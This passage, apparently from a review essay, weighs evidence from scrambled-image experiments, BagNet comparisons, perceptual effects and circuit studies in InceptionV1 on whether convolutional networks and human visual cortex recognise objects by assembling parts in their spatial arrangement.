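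Voxels in V1 tended to match the network's early layers, and voxels in later areas tended to match deeper ones. Features in deeper layers were also more complex and covered larger regions. Güçlü and van Gerven concluded that the ventral pathway has a similar gradient of complexity.

This is good evidence for the gradient, and it supports the weak form of hierarchical assembly, in which later features are built from simpler ones. It doesn't show that later areas represent how the parts of an object fit together. BagNet-33 also has a gradient, since its windows widen from 3 pixels in the early layers to 33 in the last. If the LOC contained many complex local features but no information about their arrangement, the last layers of BagNet should still predict the LOC's responses better than the first layers do.

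Ordinary photographs can't easily distinguish a voxel that responds to eyes from one that responds to eyes above a mouth, because eyes nearly always appear above a mouth. The same layer may therefore predict both. Jagadeesh and Gardner found that neither networks nor category-selective cortex made natural arrangements stand out. This adds to the doubt, since deep layers might resemble later visual areas because both contain texture-like features.

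Later visual areas respond to larger regions of the visual field, and so do deeper network layers. A layer might therefore match an area best partly because its receptive fields are about the right size, whatever features they detect. To separate depth from size, one could use BagNet and ResNet-50 to predict the same brain responses, including responses to images with the same parts in different arrangements. If ResNet-50 predicted the later areas better, especially when only the arrangement changed, the case for assembly of parts would be much stronger.

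### Perceptual tests on individual layers

The effects of arrangement on human perception can be used to test a network's layers more directly. Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, turned well-known effects into comparisons of the distances between a network's responses. If people find one pair of images more different than another pair, the network's responses to the first pair should be further apart.

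In the Thatcher effect, someone turns the eyes and mouth of a face upside down within the face. The result looks grotesque when the face is upright, but people hardly notice the change when the whole picture is upside down. For a layer of a network, one can measure the effect as

T = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

*d_upright* is the distance between the layer's responses to the normal and altered faces when both are upright, and *d_inverted* is the same distance when both are upside down. If the distances were 6 and 4, *T* would be 0.2. A positive value means the alteration changes the layer's response more when the face is upright, which is also when people notice it more.

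A bag of very small features wouldn't produce this effect if every window covered either part of an eye or mouth or part of the surrounding face, but never both. In the upright pair, the normal face has an upright eyes-and-mouth region and the altered face has an inverted one. Turning both faces upside down swaps which face has the upright region. The rest of the face is the same within each pair, so both distances depend only on the difference between upright and inverted eyes and mouths. The two distances are therefore equal, and *T* is zero.

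Jacob and colleagues found the Thatcher effect in networks trained to label objects. By the argument above, some features in those networks must respond to an eye or mouth together with its surroundings. The effect is stronger evidence of sensitivity to arrangement than a response that declines as blocks get smaller. But a feature that covers only an eye and its eyebrow would be enough to produce it, since turning the eye over changes how the two fit together. Testing BagNets with different window sizes would show how much of the face a feature must cover for the effect to appear.

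Another test uses a large shape made of small ones, such as a circle of little squares. People usually notice a change in the large shape more readily than a change in the small ones, which psychologists call the global advantage. Jacob and colleagues found that trained networks lacked it. This agrees well with the scrambling experiments, because replacing every little square with a little triangle changes nearly all the local features, while moving the squares into a different large shape leaves most of them unchanged.

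The global advantage occurred even in networks with random weights, which can't have learned to assemble parts into objects. The effect may arise because changing the large shape moves dark pixels to places that were blank, while changing the small shapes leaves most dark pixels close to where they were. A human-like effect in one layer is therefore weak evidence for a human-like process, unless the effect requires training, as the Thatcher effect does.

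### Information that a layer contains but the label ignores

A layer may respond to the arrangement of an image's parts without that response affecting the label. For example, suppose the last feature vector of ResNet-50 moves steadily further from its value for an intact photograph as researchers scramble the photograph more. This would not be enough to show that the network relies on arrangement to classify the photograph.

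The conclusion doesn't follow, because the class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the vector changes from *z* to *z′*, the difference between the logits for classes *a* and *b* changes by

(w_a − w_b) · (z′ − z)

where *w_a* and *w_b* are the lists of weights for the two classes. This is zero whenever the change in the vector is at right angles to the difference between the weights. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and 1,000 classes, and at most 999 of the differences between logits are independent. There are therefore at least 2,048 − 999 = 1,049 independent directions in which the vector could change without affecting any class probability.

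For example, a hypothetical network could have one feature that responds to fur and another that responds when a head is above a set of legs. The logit for dog is twice the fur response, and the logit for cat equals the fur response. An intact dog gives responses of 4 and 3, and a scrambled dog gives 4 and 0. The layer responds differently to the two images, but the dog and cat logits are 8 and 4 for both.

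A response may also change for reasons unrelated to arrangement. Clark and colleagues note that early layers of computational models, like early visual areas in mammals, respond strongly to scrambled images, and that these responses are associated with the fine detail that the extra edges add. A graded change in such a layer could therefore reflect how much the experimenter cut up the images.

The same distinction applies to the brain. The LOC registers something about the relations between an object's parts, yet people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment named coarsely shuffled photographs almost as well as intact ones. The experiments used different pictures and tasks, but their results are compatible with a visual system that detects how parts are arranged and often doesn't need that arrangement to name the object.

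Experimenters have to change the information inside a network, and see whether the label changes, to find out whether the network uses it. Farahat and colleagues' feature scrambling does this between two networks, and Mannes and colleagues did it within transformers by swapping the features that record position. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* applies a related idea to human vision. It breaks a letter into responses like those of neurons in V1, then randomly shifts either the responses or the simpler inputs they are built from. Each distortion imitates disorder at one stage of processing, so its effects are easier to assign to that stage than the effects of shuffling blocks.

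The table sets out how far each result supports hierarchical assembly and what further test would strengthen it.

| Result | Inference weakened | Inference left standing | Control that would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LOC responds less as the number of shuffled blocks rises (Grill-Spector and colleagues; Lerner and colleagues) | The LOC needs the arrangement of the whole object | Later areas need larger intact pieces than earlier areas do | Move whole parts without cutting them, and match coarse and fine detail |
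| The LOC's response depends less on smooth bending than on shuffling, although people recognise fewer bent objects (Freud and colleagues) | The response falls because the LOC can no longer identify the object | The LOC responds to a figure with a clear boundary | Rearrange the parts within an equally clear figure |
| Unrecognisable objects produce category patterns similar to those of intact ones (Coggan and colleagues) | A category pattern shows that an area has assembled the object | Part of the response to intact objects depends on something that scrambling removes | Vary local features and coarse outline separately |
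| Deeper layers best predict later visual areas (Güçlü and van Gerven) | Later areas represent how an object's parts fit together | Features become larger and more complex along the pathway | Compare predictions from BagNet and ResNet-50 on images with rearranged parts |
| Trained networks have a Thatcher effect (Jacob and colleagues) | The network represents the layout of the whole face | Some features relate an eye or mouth to its surroundings | Repeat the test on BagNets with several window sizes |
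| A layer's response changes steadily with scrambling | The label depends on the arrangement of parts | The layer detects some consequence of scrambling | Change only the information about arrangement inside the layer, and check the label |

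## Does object recognition depend on assembling parts?

The scrambling results suggest an argument against hierarchical assembly:

1. Convolutional networks classify most photographs correctly without information about the large-scale arrangement of an object's parts.
2. If a network can succeed without some kind of information, that information does not explain its success.
3. Hierarchical assembly therefore does not explain how convolutional networks recognise objects.

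Both premises contain some truth, but neither is right as it stands, and the conclusion covers more than they do.

### Success without large-scale arrangement

BagNet fits the first premise by design, at least for ImageNet, and some ordinary networks nearly fit it. ResNet-50 kept nearly all its correct labels when the quarters of each photograph were rearranged, VGG-16 kept most of its accuracy on texturised images, and VGG-19 recognised five of six scrambled silhouettes.

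Other results suggest that arrangement sometimes matters. When images are scrambled on a fine grid, ordinary networks misclassify most of the ones they had classified correctly, but the cuts also destroy small features, so the lost arrangement may not be the reason. Farahat and colleagues avoided the cuts by scrambling features inside the network, and accuracy still fell sharply on classes such as water towers and horse carts when the features were small. Their networks trained on sketches also depended heavily on arrangement.

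Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks rely heavily on local shape because of how they were trained, not because of their architecture. A claim about convolutional networks in general is therefore partly a claim about common training methods. The premise is defensible if it means that many networks can label most ImageNet photographs without large-scale arrangement, but then it can't rule out that recognizing a water tower depends on assembling its parts.

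### Redundant evidence

The second premise doesn't distinguish the evidence a network needs from the evidence it uses. Suppose a network scores two sources of evidence for "dog", local details and the configuration of the body, and its dog logit is the larger of the two scores. Its cat logit is always 5.

| Image | Evidence from local details | Evidence from configuration | Dog logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
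| Intact | 6 | 9 | 9 | Dog |
| Parts scrambled | 6 | 0 | 6 | Dog |
| Local details removed | 0 | 9 | 9 | Dog |
| Both altered | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cat |

On the intact picture, the arrangement of the parts determines this network's logit for "dog". The network doesn't need that arrangement, since it gives the same label when the parts are scrambled. It doesn't need local details either. The second premise would therefore imply that neither the arrangement nor the local details explain why the network labels the intact picture correctly, although it has no other evidence for "dog".

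A trained network can have a similar hidden ability. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CLIP network could tell red traffic lights from green ones after they added text naming the wrong colour, and it was right for only 3% of the images. They then disabled a group of units that responded to the text, which removed 6% of the connections in one layer, and accuracy rose to 87%. The network could recognise the colours, but the text had outweighed them. A test in which one cue dominates can therefore make another cue look useless.

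The best way to answer the redundancy objection is to remove the local details and test whether a network can still recognize objects from their configuration. Repainting a photograph comes close to doing this, and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs did badly on repainted ones. Configuration was evidently not an adequate substitute for local detail in that network. But repainting also changes small contours, which a network might need in order to find the parts, so the test is somewhat biased against the assembly account.

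Configuration could still contribute to recognition without being enough on its own. A safer second premise would be that information doesn't help explain a network's classifications if it never changes the logits, whether or not other cues are present. It is much harder to show that configuration meets this condition. Arrangement beyond the window never changes the logits in BagNet, but no experiment has shown the same for ResNet-50, which solved three times as many object anagrams as BagNet-33.

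### Better features or a different strategy

BagNet shows that local features are sufficient for most of ImageNet, but ResNet-50 could reach the same labels in another way. Brendel and Bethge answer this objection by comparing BagNet with ordinary networks. They conclude that deep networks improved on the older bag-of-features classifiers mostly through "better fine-tuning rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies". By "fine-tuning" they seem to mean finding more informative local features, not the usual technical sense of further training a trained network.

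The accuracy figures partly support the view that object recognition does not depend on assembling parts. In Geirhos and colleagues' measurements, BagNet-33 achieves nearly two thirds of the improvement in top-5 accuracy from the older classifiers to ResNet-50, without using how parts are arranged beyond each of its windows.

The balance is different when progress is measured by the reduction in errors. BagNet-33 makes 46% fewer errors than the older classifiers, and ResNet-50 makes 48% fewer than BagNet-33, so about half of the progress came after BagNet. Some of that later progress may be due to ResNet-50's larger number of weights rather than to arrangement, but whether "mostly" is accurate still depends on how progress is measured.

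"Fine-tuning" also understates how much BagNet differs from its predecessors. BagNet adds up evidence across the image much as they did, but it learns which features to detect in each window instead of relying on hand-designed measurements.

Brendel and Bethge write more cautiously in their discussion that many networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", which fits the evidence better. VGG-16 resembled BagNet closely, but they found more interaction between distant parts of the image in the deeper networks. The later results on repainted photographs and anagrams also suggest that ResNet-50 has learned something about larger structures that BagNet-33 has not.

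### What ImageNet can settle

The argument also relies heavily on one collection of photographs, ImageNet, an objection that Brendel and Bethge largely accept. In their view, local features are enough to classify its images, so networks trained on it don't have to learn how the parts of an object are related. They expect these networks to fail on cartoons, which lack the fur, eyes and other details that the networks have learned to use.

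Brendel and Bethge propose creating new tasks that local features can't solve, and using BagNet to test how well local features do on them. If BagNet-33 scored 80% on a new task, features no wider than 33 pixels would be enough to reach at least 80%. A low score would be less informative, because a better-trained network with the same window size might do better.

Doshi and colleagues made object anagrams, in which the same pieces can be arranged to form either of two animals. BagNets score near chance on these images, while the best vision transformers solve most of them. Some recognition tasks therefore require information about how pieces are arranged, at least over distances larger than BagNet's windows. But the same pieces almost never fit two real objects, so the anagrams don't show that everyday recognition requires this information.

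The features a classifier needs depend on the classes it has to tell apart. Stripes may be enough to pick out a zebra among the thousand ImageNet classes. If one of the classes were zebra-print sofas, the classifier would need something else, perhaps the legs and head or just the seam of a cushion.

BagNet still builds features in steps, up to the width of its windows, so it casts doubt only on the need for the last step in LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's account, from parts to objects. When an object is small enough to fit in one window, BagNet doesn't cast doubt on the need for that step either.

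### A car detector in InceptionV1

Researchers can also look for the assembly of parts directly by examining the connections inside a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They call a small group of features and the weights connecting them a circuit.

A unit's weights can show whether it detects whole cars or a jumble of car parts, which pictures of what excites the unit can't. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each relative position, so a unit that responds to wheels anywhere would have about the same weights for wheels across the filter. A unit that responds only to wheels in a particular place would have high weights there and low or negative weights elsewhere.

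Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cars, in a layer past the middle of the network. It receives strong input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies in the layer before. Its weights favour windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom, as on a car. This is the clearest evidence of hierarchical assembly in an ordinary classifier, because the parts, the whole and the arrangement are all visible in the connections.

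A more elaborate circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over several layers, it has separate units for left-facing and right-facing heads. Each group inhibits the other, and a later unit combines the two to respond to a head facing either way. Some units respond to a head joined to a neck, and their weights favour the head only on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were surprised, because the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of position.

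A single filter can relate parts only over a limited distance. The widest filters in this part of InceptionV1 are 5 by 5, and neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart in the image, so the centres of the features that a filter combines are at most 64 pixels apart. This is enough to relate the windows of a car to its wheels when the car is medium-sized in the image. If the car fills the photograph from side to side, the filter could relate a window to the wheel below it, but not the front bumper to the rear one.

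Olah and colleagues present their general claims about features and circuits as speculative. They tested low-level curve detectors most thoroughly, using seven kinds of evidence. They also set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their theory of how it works, and the result behaved much like the original. They had not yet tested their account of the dog-head circuit by changing its weights.

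"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" responds to the view that networks detect only texture. It argues that many of the papers behind this view are more nuanced than people tend to suggest when repeating them, and that researchers lack clear terms for distinguishing an object detector from a detector of a texture that happens to accompany the object. The paper's car circuit illustrates the difference, but it can't show how common such circuits are or how much they contribute to the labels.

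### Later studies of circuits

Rajaram and colleagues searched for the car circuit automatically. They gave 100 photographs of cars to InceptionV1 and estimated how much each unit influenced the units in the next layer. Their method recovered every unit in the original circuit and found more car units in all three layers they studied. This supports the original finding, but it also shows that InceptionV1 has several units for cars. The one with the arrangement of windows and wheels may not be essential.

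To test whether a network builds labels from intermediate detectors, researchers retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each contained two ImageNet objects, such as a sports car and a loafer, side by side on a plain background. The network had to name the pair. When they disabled the connections of the sports-car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to every pair that included a loafer. It had evidently used separate groups of units to recognize the car and the loafer.

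This is good causal evidence that networks combine simpler detectors into more complex ones, but not that arrangement matters. A picture of a sports car and a loafer has the same label whichever object is on the left, so a bag of features could also produce that label if its features could identify each object.

The same experiment casts doubt on reading circuits from weights. When Rajaram and colleagues chose units by the size of their weights, as Olah and colleagues had done, disabling those units barely changed accuracy. A large weight has little effect if the unit that feeds it is rarely active. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) likewise found weight size a relatively poor guide to which connections a feature needs. When connections were selected by better criteria, a sparse set of paths through the layers could reproduce a feature's responses fairly well.

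A unit named after one part, such as a "wheel detector", may also respond to other things. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) found combinations of filters that covered some kinds of object part well but also responded to other things, and called them weak part detectors. Olah and colleagues report a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units, many of which mainly detect dogs, so it is hard to trace the car circuit as far as the label.

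One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used one to find detectors for curves at orientations that no single unit covered. Studies of single units can therefore miss features that the network spreads over many units, and these might include features for how parts are arranged.

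In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) traced such distributed features through whole networks. They grouped similar image segments at each layer of VGG-16 and estimated how strongly each group contributed to groups in later layers. For the class "tow truck", groups for wheels and for asphalt contributed to a group for a wheel on the road. The last layer had one group for the truck and one for its surroundings, including roads and trees. Both strongly influenced the label, so some of what the network assembles isn't part of the object.

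Kowal and colleagues averaged each segment's features over all positions before grouping them, so their results show which features contribute to which, but not whether a wheel has to be above the asphalt. One of their examples looks more like adding up evidence than assembling parts. A ResNet-50 represented a tricycle's wheels and handlebars as those of a tricycle but still labelled it a rickshaw, apparently because the folding hood and the background matched a rickshaw.

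Work on vision transformers, like the scrambling experiments, has to distinguish what is sufficient for recognition from what is necessary. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for circuits, the sets of connections a transformer needs to recognise a class. They call a circuit faithful if the network performs about as well when only that circuit receives information about the object. A faithful circuit is sufficient for the task, but the intact network may also use other connections.

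One method for finding circuits compares a photograph with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. This method could be adapted to test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. If the copy instead contained the same object with its parts rearranged, the method should pick out the connections that carry information about that arrangement.

### How such a circuit can tolerate scrambling

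A network with a car detector like InceptionV1's could still label many scrambled cars correctly. The detector could raise the car logit for intact pictures, while headlights, number plates and shiny paint could raise it enough through other paths in the network to identify the scrambled ones.

Olah and colleagues mention in passing that in InceptionV1, parts of a dog's head also influence the later head detectors more directly, without going through the units for left- and right-facing heads. A dog with a misplaced snout could still activate the later detectors by this route.

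Ordinary networks classify scrambled images well when the squares are large and badly when they are small. A network full of circuits like the car detector should do the same, because swapping only the quarters of a photograph leaves many car windows in the same square as the wheels below them, while an eight-by-eight grid would separate nearly all of them. But a network that only counts features about 33 pixels wide should also do this, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of network.

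A more direct test would be to swap the positions of the windows and wheels in pictures of cars and record the car detector's response. If the response fell, an experimenter could restore it to its normal value and measure how much the car logit recovered. This would show how much of the network's confidence depends on the arrangement that the circuit detects.

### The argument against each form of the claim

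The scrambled-image results do not count against the weak form of hierarchical assembly, which says that networks build later features from simpler ones. BagNet itself builds features this way, and the circuit studies show some of the steps.

The intermediate form adds that the arrangement of parts matters up to some scale. The argument doesn't refute this either, because its first premise is only about large-scale arrangement. The car and dog-head circuits are direct evidence for the intermediate form, and they suggest that in InceptionV1 arrangement can matter over distances greater than the width of BagNet-33's windows.

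The argument works against the strong claim that recognition requires the configuration of the whole object. Successful recognition without that configuration is enough to refute the claim, so the doubtful second premise isn't needed. BagNet and the coarsely shuffled photographs show such success for most of ImageNet. Some people may claim only that networks normally use the whole configuration. Redundancy makes that claim harder to refute, but it has little direct support in convolutional networks, since even the car detector relates parts over a limited distance.

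### Networks and people

These findings don't apply directly to human vision. BagNet's accuracy shows that ordinary photographs contain enough local detail to identify most of the objects in them. People could use the same detail, but that doesn't mean they recognise objects by adding it up.

One could make a similar argument about people, since they can name coarsely shuffled photographs. Redundancy is an even clearer problem for this argument than for the one about networks, because people can report what they notice. The student who described a scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar had plainly noticed that the parts were in the wrong places.

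Findings about circuits in artificial networks can't be assumed to apply to people either. Olah and colleagues suggest that artificial and biological networks might develop similar features, and give the example of curve detectors, which neuroscientists also believe exist in brains. They offer only anecdotal evidence that different artificial networks share features, and that evidence covers low-level features such as curves. A car detector in InceptionV1 is therefore evidence of how one network can assemble parts, and experiments on people are needed to find out whether they do it in a similar way.
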